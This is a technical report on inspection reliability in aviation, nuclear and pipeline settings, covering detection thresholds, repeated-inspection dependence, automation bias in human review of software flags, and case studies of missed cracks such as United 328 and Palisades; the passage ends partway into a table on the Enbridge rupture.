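Cost is lowest when the threshold is set at the signal where the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) derives a fuller version that uses the costs of repair and failure.

In the example, (1 − p) / p is 4,999. If a miss and a false call cost the same, the threshold with the lowest expected cost would be about 4.2, and the machine would catch only 26% of the defects. This threshold also gives the highest accuracy, so a developer who tunes a machine for accuracy is treating the two errors as equally costly.

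*Optimal operating point on FROC*, a chapter on medical imaging software, acknowledges that the costs are difficult to quantify in practice. It can be easier to use the rule in reverse and find the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. At 1.88, the defect curve is about 1.5 times as high as the noise curve, so this threshold is cheapest if a miss costs about 3,300 times as much as a false call (4,999 / 1.5).

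| Threshold | Defects detected | False-call rate | Parts flagged | Defects passed, on average | Cost of a miss, in false calls, that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.68 | 80% | 0.4% | 380 | 4 | 190 |
| 1.88 | 95% | 3% | 3,018 | 1 | 3,300 |
| 1.20 | 99% | 11.5% | 11,500 | 0.2 | 36,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds about 8,500 false calls and catches an average of 0.8 more defects, or more than 10,000 extra reviews per additional defect caught. That much extra reviewing may be sensible for turbine disks but probably isn't for bottle caps.

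A standard threshold can be a poor fit for a particular job. In a hypothetical example from *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, a failure costs 800 times as much as a repair. Without inspection, the expected cost is 0.94 times the cost of a repair. Inspection with the best threshold lowers it to 0.65, but a threshold about twice as high lowers it only to 0.70, losing about a sixth of the benefit.

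### Tuning for detection and reviewing the flags

Safety-critical industries often set inspections to catch more defects and accept the extra review. Nuclear standards assume that plants repair every defect they find, and treat the cost of unnecessary repairs as negligible compared with safety. Some early aircraft studies left false calls out of their detection curves on the grounds that an unnecessary repair could only make the structure more reliable. Disregarding false calls is harder to defend for bridges, where repairs can be very expensive.

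False calls are less of a problem when there is a second check, because most of them then lead to another look instead of a repair. According to NTIAC, an inspection whose signal and noise overlap heavily is unfit to be the main test but may be useful as a prescreen before a more discriminating one. EPRI's reactor-head tool is a prescreen of this kind. In field trials it flagged an average of about 3% of the data, according to EPRI Journal, even though EPRI had tuned it towards detection. The 3% is a share of all the data and includes harmless features that an analyst should look at, so it isn't a false-call rate.

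If inspecting a reactor head produces four miles of data, flagging 3% of it leaves about 630 feet to review. EPRI reports that one field trial cut the review from four days to about four hours, during an outage when the reactor can't produce power. The analyst also judges one suspicious region after another instead of scanning long stretches of normal data. A single quarter-inch indication would still make up only about one part in 30,000 of what the analyst reads.

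The review load matters because a tired or sceptical reviewer may dismiss a real defect. In the example with 100,000 parts, suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the defective parts that the machine flags. Machine and reviewer together then catch 85.5% of defects (0.95 × 0.90). Lowering the threshold to 1.20 raises the machine's detection rate from 95% to 99%, but lengthens the review from 25 hours to 96, at 30 seconds per part. If the reviewer's detection rate drops below about 86% under that load, the lower threshold lets more defects through overall.

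Engineers can sometimes lower the flag rate without sacrificing detection. At the start of its 2022 field trial at a US plant, EPRI ran its tool on data from the plant's previous outage, and the tool flagged about 5% of it. A harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering the tool. The team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's own files, which cut the flag rate to 2%, and used benchmark data to check that detection had not suffered. Raising the threshold would also have cut the flag rate, but at the risk of missing cracks. But once a tool is qualified, a plant cannot retrain it this way without invalidating the qualification. The flag rate is still worth recording, because a rise in false calls can be an early sign of drift in the equipment or the data.

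### How crack growth sets the interval

Aircraft engineers plan for missed cracks by designing and inspecting a structure so that it can safely carry a crack until someone finds it, an approach called damage tolerance. *Fatigue issues in aircraft maintenance and repairs* (Goranson, 1997) describes the three elements Boeing uses: the largest damage the structure can withstand, the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to that size, and a programme of inspections within that time.

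The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) turns this into a simple rule. Engineers assume that each part starts with a crack in the worst place and orientation, and calculate how long it would take to reach the critical size. The first inspection is due halfway through that time. If inspectors find nothing, the engineers assume that a crack just too small to detect reliably is still there. The next inspection is due after half the time this crack would take to become critical:

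interval = ½ × (time to reach the critical size − time to reach the detectable size)

The U.S. Air Force's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) defines the detectable size as a90/95. For a hand-held eddy current probe on an open, flat aluminium surface, the Air Force assumes a crack 0.25 inches long, or 0.20 inches if the inspector guides the probe with a straight edge.

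Suppose a crack doubles in length every 2,000 flight hours and becomes critical at 2 inches. It takes 6,000 hours to grow from 0.25 inches to 2 inches, so inspections are due every 3,000 hours. In the worst case, inspectors get one good chance to find the crack, when it is 0.71 inches long, and another just as it becomes critical. If they inspected every 1,500 hours instead, they would have three chances before it became critical, at lengths of 0.42, 0.71 and 1.19 inches. Using the straight edge would extend the 3,000-hour interval to about 3,300 hours.

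Planning for only half the available time leaves a margin for errors in the growth estimate, but it can disappear quickly. Goranson notes that a change of about 15% in stress can easily change the time available for detection by a factor of two. The rule also doesn't say how likely inspectors are to find the crack. Boeing therefore calculated the chance of detection across all the planned inspections, including routine visual checks, and converted it to a rating:

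chance of detection = 1 − 1 / 2^rating

The rating expresses the overall chance of detecting damage as an equivalent number of inspections that each have a 50% chance of detecting it. A rating of 10 means a 99.9% chance of finding the damage.

Boeing used airlines' service records to estimate how often visual inspections detected cracks, allowing for cracks that nobody had found yet. Inspectors usually missed cracks 20 to 50 times for each time they detected one.

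### Why three inspections may not be three chances

If three inspections each have a 90% chance of finding a crack, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) only if the misses are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* calls it a widespread misconception that repeated inspections must be better.

Suppose 5% of cracks are in places the probe can't reach, and inspectors find the rest 94.7% of the time, so the average detection rate is 90%. After three inspections, inspectors have found almost all the reachable cracks and none of the others, so about 5% of all cracks remain undetected. That is 50 times the 0.1% that would remain if each inspection independently had a 90% chance of finding any crack.

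Real cracks can stay hidden in much the same way. Goranson describes a crack under a metal sheet and sealant that an inspector cannot see until its tip grows past their edge. When manufacturers strengthen a bolt hole by stretching the metal around it, a crack can grow below the surface, and a surface probe can miss it until it extends well beyond the hole. Repeated misses can also come from the people and the records. An inspector may reuse unsuitable settings or trust an earlier report that found nothing. Two people who read the same recording can easily miss the same crack. Analysts at the Palisades nuclear plant missed one crack for 12 years.

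Coppe, Haftka and two colleagues measured how much such lasting differences matter in *A Statistical Model for Estimating Probability of Crack Detection* (2008). They reanalysed 2,603 results from a 1970s Air Force study in which 62 technicians looked for 43 cracks. A model based only on crack size matched 55% of the individual results. When they gave each technician and each location its own detection threshold and allowed for some inconsistency, the model matched about 72%. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between technicians.

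In the simulated X-ray study by Xia and colleagues, by contrast, differences between cracks mattered far more than differences between inspectors. Sending a different inspector next time helps prevent repeated misses when inspectors vary widely, but a crack that is hard to see needs another angle or method. For example, the Air Force finds that a rotating probe inside a strengthened bolt hole works about as well as it does in an ordinary hole.

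A crack becomes easier to find as it grows. Suppose three successive inspections have detection rates of 90%, 95% and 99%. If misses are independent, the chance that all three inspections miss the crack is one in 20,000. If misses are as dependent as possible, any crack missed at the last inspection was also missed at the first two, and the chance is one in 100. A planner who can't estimate the dependence can use one in 100 as a cautious figure, provided the three rates are right for the cracks being inspected.

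Repeating an inspection can still be worthwhile when misses are partly dependent. *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections Based on Correlated Probability* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that combining two sets of dependent eddy current results reduced the uncertainty in the probability of detection (POD). But dependence matters a great deal when planners use less sensitive inspections more often. *Enhancing Damage Tolerance Analysis with Method-Specific Probability of Detection Data* (Fohrman, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the cumulative POD so that planners have this option. Two inspections that each detect 90% of cracks match one that detects 99% only if their misses are independent. If both miss the same cracks, they could miss up to ten times as many as the single inspection.

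Under the Air Force rule, engineers assume that a crack of nearly detectable size remains, however many clean inspections a part has had, and they schedule the next inspection accordingly. This avoids multiplying probabilities, but it depends on the assumed size being right. The Air Force therefore requires a root-cause investigation whenever inspectors miss a crack of significant size, and uses the findings to revise its assumed sizes where appropriate.

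More inspections alone are not acceptable for some kinds of damage. Many small cracks can form in neighbouring parts of an ageing airframe and suddenly join up, which leaves little time to find them. Where such widespread damage is likely, the FAA requires manufacturers to replace or modify the structure before the damage occurs, and allows inspections only as a supplement.

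## Dividing the decision between machine and inspector

A software-assisted inspection can miss a defect because the software fails to flag it or a person dismisses the flag. The chance of each depends on how much of the data the person reads and whether they see the software's output first.

### Four ways to share the work

ENIQ's guidance on machine learning describes four ways to divide the work between a person and software. In the first, the person analyses all the data as usual and the software then screens the same data independently. In the second, the software marks suspicious areas but the person still reads everything. In the third, the person saves time by reading only the flagged areas. In the fourth, the software decides alone.

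| Arrangement | Who can catch a defect that the machine misses | Who answers for unflagged data |
|---|---|---|
| Machine checks after the person | The person, who has already read everything | The analyst |
| Machine marks while the person reads everything | The person, if the marks don't draw attention away from the rest | The analyst |
| Person reads only what the machine flags | Nobody | The organisation that relies on the machine |
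| Machine decides alone | Nobody | The organisation that relies on the machine |

When inspectors read only the areas a model flags, the organisation that chose the model has to answer in practice for what the model leaves unflagged. ENIQ describes the model as taking over responsibility for areas without indications, but a model can't hold a certificate or answer to a regulator, and Lloyd's Register keeps responsibility with qualified people and organisations.

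Kinsey, who heads the certification arm of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, writes in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* that certification rules were written on the premise that a trained, qualified human reads the data, makes the decision and signs for it. Kinsey says AI is now challenging that premise. In September 2026, BINDT (2026) announced the report of a workshop on what regulators, insurers and the law would require before accepting automated decisions.

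ENIQ concludes that the software needs qualification in all four arrangements, including when it only checks a finished human analysis. Although the usual inspection still takes place in that case, ENIQ says the software's results may influence the analyst even when the two analyses are meant to be independent.

In the example with 100,000 parts, a reviewer who sees only flagged parts and dismisses 10% of the correct flags raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 14.5%. On average, 2.9 of the 20 defective parts then get through instead of one.

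Suppose the reviewer instead inspects all 100,000 parts without seeing the flags and again misses 10% of defects. A defect counts as found if either the machine or the reviewer reports it. The miss rate is then 0.5% if their misses are independent, and 5% if the reviewer misses everything the machine misses. Both rates are much lower than 14.5%, but at 30 seconds per part the inspection takes 833 hours instead of 25.

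### Trainees who checked a faulty report

The 10% dismissal rate is an assumption, but *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) provides evidence of what people do with a machine's results. In its experiment, 70 trainee inspectors checked what they believed was an automated evaluation of eddy current scans. The scans showed welds on canisters for spent nuclear fuel and contained 36 real indications. The trainees had all the images as well as the evaluation, so they could find indications that it had left out.

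Bertović had written the report and planted seven errors in it. The table shows how many of these errors the trainees accepted. It excludes two people who got almost every size wrong.

| Type of error | Planted | Accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed indication | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 |
| All errors | 7 | 3.79 |

The trainees accepted 54% of the errors, and each accepted at least one. Bertović had told half of them that the software was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, but this made no measurable difference.

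The instructions required trainees to measure every indication, but in the 44 complete screen recordings only 39% did so. Those who accepted two or three of the missed indications had zoomed in and measured less often than those who accepted one or none. Trainees with a low score for risk-taking accepted more of the wrong sizes and false calls (2.4 out of four, compared with 1.7), but not more of the missed indications.

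Trainees who caught one of the software's errors among the first seven indications accepted 2.9 errors on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. Catching an error early may have made them more careful, though careful people would probably catch one sooner anyway. Bertović had shuffled the images, and trainees who happened to see an error early tended to catch one early, so an early catch depended partly on chance.

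About 71% of the trainees also changed at least one correct size, and 15% rejected at least one correct detection. Bertović suspects that many of the sizing changes happened because trainees misunderstood a rule or mishandled a spreadsheet, so they may not reflect distrust of the software. Such changes would still matter in a plant, because the measured size helps determine whether a flaw is acceptable.

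The trainees reduced the number of missed indications from 3 to about 2.1 but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. If they had looked only at the indications in the report, they could not have recovered any of the missed ones, and the 0.3 correct detections they wrongly rejected on average would have raised the misses to about 3.3. Reading everything was therefore worthwhile, even though they did it imperfectly.

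The experiment had no group that evaluated the images without a report, so it can't show how often trainees overlooked the planted misses because they trusted the software. In another of Bertović's experiments, people working alone on ultrasonic images missed only about one indication in 37. This suggests that many trainees could have found more of the planted misses without the report, although the two experiments used different images.

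### Why rare defects are harder to catch

The trainees rejected only about 1% of the correct detections, compared with 10% in the factory example. But 33 of the 35 indications in their report were real, while only about one in 160 flagged parts in the factory example is defective.

In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. After many items without a target, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

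The rule for the cheapest threshold gives an idea of how much the demand for stronger evidence could matter. Suppose defective parts look suspicious to a reviewer by an average of three standard deviations more than good ones, and the reviewer tries to make as few errors as possible. If p is the share of defective parts, the reviewer should report a defect above

threshold = 3/2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 3

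| Defective parts among those reviewed | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 7% |
| 1 in 160 | 3.19 | 58% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4.34 | 91% |

The reviewer sees defects equally well in all three cases and differs only in willingness to report them. Real inspectors know that a miss is worse than a false call, so they should not raise their threshold this far. But even half the shift would give a miss rate of 26% at one in 160, well above the assumed 10%.

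This is an argument for flagged-only reading, because the machine raises the share of defective parts among those the reviewer sees from one in 5,000 to one in 160. It is also a reason to be wary of trials with many defects. Half the cases in a well-known mammography experiment were cancers, and Bertović notes that its researchers gave a similar warning about applying their results to everyday screening.

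### How people come to follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied it with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, 42 of the students received an automated diagnosis that they could check against the system's readings. Another 14 had to diagnose the fault themselves.

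After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, while only one of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on the contradictory readings, but those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis:

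- six had not checked all the necessary readings
- four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed
- one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway

Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for inspection software that records which regions an analyst has opened, or that makes the operator tick a box beside each indication. These records can show that someone skipped a region, but not that they took in what was there.

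The second experiment also tested how the bias develops. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 4.5% of them followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the students who had never seen the aid fail. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either five or 20, had no clear effect. Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after its first failure and then slowly recovered, but those who had seen an early failure kept checking carefully.

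Running a life-support simulator is very different from reading a weld scan, and the students had only a few hours of practice. The mammography experiment is closer to inspection. According to Bertović, experienced readers who used detection software found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed or marked in the wrong place than readers who worked without it. The marks seem to have drawn attention away from unmarked areas. A person who reads everything with the software's marks on the screen may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who reads without them.

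### When someone else will check

Inspection companies also use a second person as a safeguard. Bertovic (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, reports on workshops where small groups of experts identified 90 ways the evaluation of inspection data can fail. One possible cause was too much trust in automation. The evaluation can reveal scanning mistakes, but mistakes in the evaluation itself are harder, and sometimes impossible, to detect afterwards.

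The experts suggested having a second person evaluate the data, but people often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Bertović tested for this with 29 people, mostly trainees, who evaluated the same 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. Their detection rate did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

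In a companion experiment, 55 people checked an invented partner's report, which contained 13 errors. Some read that the partner was highly experienced, but this did not make them less careful. On average, the participants improved the report by finding missing indications and removing false calls, but they left as many sizing errors as before.

These results are only weak evidence that a second check doesn't reduce effort. About a third of the partner's report was wrong, so the checkers could soon tell it was unreliable. Everyone also worked anonymously in a single session, unlike inspectors who sign their reports and do the same job for years.

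Other experiments have found reduced effort. Bertović describes a 2013 study by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel in which people who believed they shared the job of monitoring an automated process checked it less than people who worked alone, which made them more likely to miss a failure. The effect was smaller when they expected the researchers to record their individual performance and give them feedback.

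A second check may not include a second look at the data, and a checker who reads only the report sheet cannot find a defect that isn't on it. German nuclear rules require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests of important components independently, although the two inspectors often know each other and the earlier results. Practitioners told Bertović that in other industries a supervisor usually checks only the report sheet.

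### Two readers and the same crack

Two people can miss the same crack without influencing each other, simply because it is hard to see. The simulated X-ray study by Xia and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how often. At a depth of 53 microns, a randomly chosen inspector misses about 10% of cracks. Of the four sources of variation in the study's model, two inspectors who look at the same crack share only the one that comes from the crack itself, so the correlation between their detection thresholds is

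ρ = 14.85² / (14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78² + 2.09²) = 220.5 / 242.5 = 0.91

Both miss the crack if their thresholds are both above 53 microns. Numerical integration gives a 7.0% probability of this for two normally distributed thresholds with this correlation. The same calculation works for an inspector who reads the image again, with a correlation of 0.98.

| Second reading | Chance that both readings miss the crack |
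|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 1.0% |
| By a different inspector | 7.0% |
| By the same inspector | 8.7% |

A second inspector therefore finds only about three of every ten cracks the first one missed, rather than the nine expected if their misses were independent.

The estimate is rough because the study had only five inspectors. If the spread between inspectors were at the top of its 95% interval, the correlation would be 0.46 and both would miss about 3%, still three times the figure if their misses were independent.

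The benefit also depends on how a company combines the two readings. If it acts only when both inspectors report a crack, the miss rate rises to 13%, higher than with one inspector. Under the German rules, the two inspectors discuss their results until they sufficiently agree. This can remove a false call, but it could also remove a correct report of a crack that only one of them saw.

A human and a machine may have less in common as inspectors than two humans do. A faint crack in an X-ray might differ from its background by only about 70 of the detector's grey levels, a difference that can disappear when a monitor compresses the full range into 256 shades. Software can read the original values, and it doesn't lose concentration after hours of clean images. But an experienced person may recognise a crack unlike any in the software's training data.

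EPRI's software flagged cracks in reactor heads that analysts had overlooked at several successive inspections, which is some evidence that software can catch cracks people miss. If the correlation between human and machine thresholds were 0.5, for example, and each missed 10% of cracks, both would miss 3.2%. But Xia and colleagues did not test any software, so the true correlation for their images is unknown. Both will miss a crack that leaves no trace in the image.

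ENIQ expects learned software to be much more repeatable than inspectors, whose performance varies. That helps when a plant needs trial performance to carry over to the real inspection. It also means that rerunning a frozen model on the same file will find nothing new.

### Weighing the remedies

In blind double reading, two people evaluate the data without seeing each other's results. Bertović recommends that neither know who the other is. If a plant calls in a second inspector because the first found a serious defect, the second shouldn't know that either. Blind double reading is hard to arrange in a small company, and it doubles the reading time. It also does little to catch defects that are hard for everyone to find, like the slits that all three analysts missed in the Swedish trial. For those, a new scan from another angle is probably a better use of the second person's time.

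If inspectors record their own results before seeing the software's, the software can't bias their first reading. The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. Unaided students in the life-support experiment rarely misidentified the fault, and mammography readers working without the software found more of the cancers it had missed. Inspectors could still put in less effort if they know software will check their work, and Bertović's experiment with an imaginary human partner doesn't rule this out.

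The main drawback of having the analyst read first is that the software saves no time. An analyst would still have to read all four miles of data from a reactor head and then settle any disagreements with the software. Someone also has to ensure that analysts don't drop their own correct findings when the software disagrees. Where a plant has the time, this arrangement has the strongest case, because the analyst and the software are likely to miss different defects, and the software doesn't affect the analyst's first judgement.

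Requiring a written reason for each dismissed flag takes less work, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bertović summarises research in which making people accountable for their decisions affected how students used an automated aid, but the same effect did not appear in professional pilots. Requiring the reason to include the measured signal might help with looking-but-not-seeing, since four of the students in Manzey's experiment could not have given such a reason correctly. It would also leave a record for a later reviewer to check.

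In the factory example, though, nearly all of the 3,018 flags are false. Spending a minute on each explanation would add about 50 hours to the 25-hour review, and people who write thousands of explanations may start to copy them. A factory could require explanations only for strong signals, but weak ones would then have less protection.

Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of feedback on inspectors in a very small trial, reported in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*. The participants were the nine people on a Level III course whose results served as a rough comparison for the 2019 neural network. The researchers gave them sets of 150 ultrasonic images, many without flaws. One group practised on a version that showed their hits, misses and false calls after every image, while the other practised without feedback. The researchers excluded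 one person who had made 1,290 false calls, which left four people in each group.

Three of the four people who received feedback improved significantly. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones, so that person's a90/95 did not improve. The comparison was small, and the feedback group also had more practice, which could explain part of the improvement. Everyone in that group completed three or four full sets of images, while three people in the other group completed one and the fourth completed two.

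The experiments on automation bias suggest that feedback should also cover the machine's mistakes. Telling Bertović's trainees that the software was not always correct made no difference, but Manzey's students were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. Training could therefore include files in which the software misses a crack that the trainee can find.

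Too many such examples could lead to disuse. In military target-detection experiments that Bertović reviews, 67% to 84% of participants underused an automated aid. The researchers saw this tendency after people had watched an aid make mistakes. Trainers would also need to show the software's successes, in roughly realistic proportion to its failures. They would need recordings with known answers, since inspectors in a plant may never learn about a crack they missed.

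## Cases where a recorded defect was passed as sound

Experiments show that people sometimes accept a machine's misses and dismiss its correct flags. Accident investigators have found the same errors in real inspections. They learn most when the inspection left a recording, because they can see what the inspector saw.

An inspection of a defective part can fail at four points:

- signal absent: the sensor records nothing usable from the defect
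- signal unflagged: the recording contains a signal, but neither software nor a person picks it out
- flag dismissed: software or a person picks out the signal, and a person then judges it harmless
- finding not acted on: the inspectors report the defect, but the owner leaves it in service without a closer look

### A warm spot marked "paint"

On 13 February 2018, a fan blade broke off in the right engine of United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777 on its way to Honolulu. The engine lost most of its inlet and cowling, and blade fragments punctured the fuselage in two places just below the windows. The crew landed safely and nobody was hurt.

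The blade was made of hollow titanium, and the crack had started on an inside wall. The engine's maker, Pratt & Whitney, had developed thermal acoustic imaging in about 2005 to find such cracks. An inspector coats the blade with heat-conducting paint and attaches transducers that make it vibrate. The faces of a crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera detects the heat on the blade's surface. Software enhances the image, and the inspector decides what caused each warm spot, since loose paint and grit inside the blade can also cause them.

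The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the blade had been through this inspection twice. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report*, the March 2010 image had a small indication where the crack started, and in July 2015 there was a larger one in the same area. Both times, the inspector attributed the indication to paint and passed the blade. The 2015 record includes the note "paint".

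Bad paint is a plausible explanation for one warm spot, but much less so for two in the same place five years apart, because inspectors repaint the blade for each test. Comparing the two images would have strongly suggested a growing crack. The inspector could also have sent the blade to a process engineer, who could have checked it with ultrasound or X-rays.

The NTSB put most of the blame on training. Pratt & Whitney had classed thermal acoustic imaging as a "new and emerging technology", which under normal industry practice meant that it needed no formal training programme or inspector certification. The company still classed it that way 13 years later, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. The inspector who passed the blade in 2015 had about 40 hours of on-the-job training from a colleague. By comparison, certification in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600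 hours of practical experience. Pratt & Whitney once offered a course on thermal acoustic imaging, but kept its two inspectors working on a backlog of blades instead.

The inspector also told investigators that the engineers never let him know whether the blades he rejected were cracked. Without that feedback, it would have been hard to learn which warm spots indicated cracks. By January 2023, the company had inspected at least 9,606 blades, and 20 blades were known to have cracked, including three that had broken off completely in flight. If, hypothetically, 5% of the inspected blades had a faint warm spot, including all the cracked ones, an inspector who blamed paint or grit every time would be right about 96% of the time.

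Conditions in the inspection room made innocent explanations for unusual scans even more common. Afternoon sun through the large windows caused ghost images. In summer, the camera also picked up workers who came in from the hot shop floor to cool off.

Pratt & Whitney has since written a training curriculum, tinted the windows and installed flashing lights to keep people out during a scan. It also reviewed the stored inspection records of all 9,606 blades.

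### The blade that passed a second review

One of those records belonged to a blade on another United 777. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023), software marked two low-level indications on the blade in April 2016. The inspector called them "extraneous" and attributed them to camera noise or loose grit. The written procedure required either a second scan with fresh paint or a team review, but investigators found no record of either. After the 2018 failure, reviewers re-examined the images and accepted the original interpretation.

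The blade broke off on 20 February 2021, about five minutes after United 328 left Denver. The engine caught fire, and parts of it fell across about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB concluded that the two indications probably came from the crack that broke the blade. Marks on the fracture surface suggest that the crack took about 3,150 flights to grow from 0.063 to 0.199 inches, and the blade made 2,979 flights after the 2016 inspection. The crack was therefore probably only a little over 0.06 inches deep when the inspector dismissed the indications. Its small size makes the mistake easier to understand than the one in 2015, but the procedure required a second look rather than relying on the inspector to interpret a faint signal correctly.

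When reviewers re-examined the old image after the 2018 failure, they knew that a colleague had recently passed a cracked blade, but the marks in the image had already been explained as camera noise. A new scan with fresh paint would have tested that explanation, since camera noise would be unlikely to reappear in the same two places.

The inspection interval was also too long. Blades were due for inspection every 6,500 flights, and this one failed after fewer than half that many. Pratt & Whitney now requires thermal imaging every 1,000 flights, which would have given inspectors two more chances to find the crack, with a third inspection due 21 flights after the blade broke. The company has also added an ultrasonic test every 275 flights, which can find smaller cracks and would have given inspectors ten more chances.

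The ultrasonic test also produces false calls. By January 2023, it had flagged 102 blades. Pratt & Whitney cut open 15 of them, prioritizing those most likely to be cracked, and confirmed cracks in nine.

### The nozzle that two analysts missed

In spring 2012, contract analysts at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina read ultrasonic scans of the nozzles, which are tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. They found cracks in four nozzles but missed a crack in a fifth. The following May, the plant asked the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to reread the scans before the next outage, and EPRI's reviewers found a 0.26-inch indication of the missed crack. Two days later, the plant shut down from 98% power. A new scan showed that the crack went about a quarter of the way through the tube wall and had not leaked.

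Inspectors interviewed seven Level III examiners for the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013). All seven agreed that the indication was visible in the 2012 data, and a qualified examiner would have been expected to find it. But they already knew where it was, which can make a faint signal seem obvious. According to Sanquist and colleagues, the plant's own investigators considered the indication hard to detect.

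Two qualified analysts had reviewed all the data in 2012, though perhaps not independently. They worked close together in a cramped, noisy room, and the contractor's analysts gave inconsistent answers about whether they had read the scans separately. One of the two had worked 24 days without a day off, and the other 17.

These conditions may have contributed to the miss, but it is hard to be sure. The contractor's analysts told the NRC that such conditions were typical of outages at other plants, and the 2012 examination found four other cracks. Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2013-001-00* (2013) gives the root cause as a lack of rules to ensure independent analysis and to control fatigue and distraction. It adds that staff had not held and documented the required formal pre-job briefings.

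Neither the contract nor the industry code had required two independent readings. For the 2013 scans, the plant used two teams from the contractor, one from EPRI and one from its own staff. The four teams worked separately and compared their results only afterwards. The plant also began to examine the lid at every refuelling outage, according to the NRC's *Harris Special Inspection* (2013).

The NRC decided that the case raised no general safety concern about how examiners qualify, partly because the existing rules had led inspectors to find the vast majority of indications. But that record leaves out any indications that every inspector missed. At the time, the Palisades plant in Michigan was running with a crack that analysts had already failed to report in four examinations.

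### Eleven years of scans at Palisades

In November 2018, an inspection of the outside of the Palisades reactor lid found dried boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, beside one of the nozzles. The contractor, Framatome, had just scanned that nozzle with ultrasound and reported no flaw. When NRC inspectors asked whether the scan contained any sign of a leak, Framatome's analysts rechecked the data and found a 1.4-inch crack through the tube wall and a signal from the leak itself. Further checks found flaws in two more nozzles.

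The crack had been detectable since 2007. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (2019), analysts misclassified the signals in all seven examinations from 2007 to 2018, though Sanquist and colleagues count eight such examinations.

The analysts knew how to recognise this kind of crack. All of them had passed tests with cracks on both the inner and outer surfaces of a tube. But Framatome's staff had not seen a crack start on the inner surface since about 2002, so they concentrated on the outer surface. They attributed the signal to the tube's inner shape, and later analysts accepted that explanation.

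Sanquist and Harrison compare this to an error that radiologists call "satisfaction of report", in which a reader relies too much on an earlier report and misses something. In one study they cite, it contributed to 6% of radiology errors. Failure to consult earlier images or reports contributed to another 5%, so hiding old results from analysts could create new misses. It would be safer for analysts to read the new scan first and look at the old ones afterwards.

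At Palisades, the analysts compared each scan only with the one before it, which hid the crack's growth. If a crack lengthens by 0.1 inches between scans and measurements are uncertain by about the same amount, each comparison with the previous scan could pass for measurement error. By the eighth scan, however, the crack would be 0.7 inches longer than in the first, which would be hard to attribute to the tube's shape.

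The plant's owner, Entergy, partly blamed an earlier decision to stop using eddy currents to check the nozzles. The NRC was not convinced, because the ultrasonic method was also qualified to find cracks on the inner surface. Entergy admitted that it had not pressed the contractor on whether its analysts worked independently, and that it had never formally reviewed the Shearon Harris case. It also had not reviewed a nozzle leak that occurred earlier in 2018 at its own Indian Point plant.

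Framatome trained its analysts on the signals they had missed, had them recheck the other nozzles, and repaired the three with flaws. In March 2020, NRC inspectors visited the company to check its changes to the examination procedure (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Follow-up Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc*).

The NRC rated the safety significance of both nuclear cases as very low. At Palisades, though, a continuing leak could have corroded the lid and increased the risk of a serious loss of cooling water.

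### A pipeline crack with the wrong label

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. Operators did not realise this for more than 17 hours, during which they restarted the pumps twice. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

Five years before the pipe burst, an ultrasonic tool travelled through it and recorded the crack. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) found that the inspection contractor, PII, had reported six crack features on the section that later burst. One was 51.6 inches long and lay directly over the point of rupture.

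The tool had reported 7,257 features along the 293-mile line, so Enbridge used written rules to decide where to dig down to the pipe for a closer look. One set of rules covered "crack-like" features and another covered "crack fields", which are groups of cracks. A junior analyst at PII had correctly labelled all six features as crack fields. During the final quality check, a supervisor changed the labels to crack-like.

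| | Crack-like (label in the report) | Crack field (correct label) |
|---|---|---|
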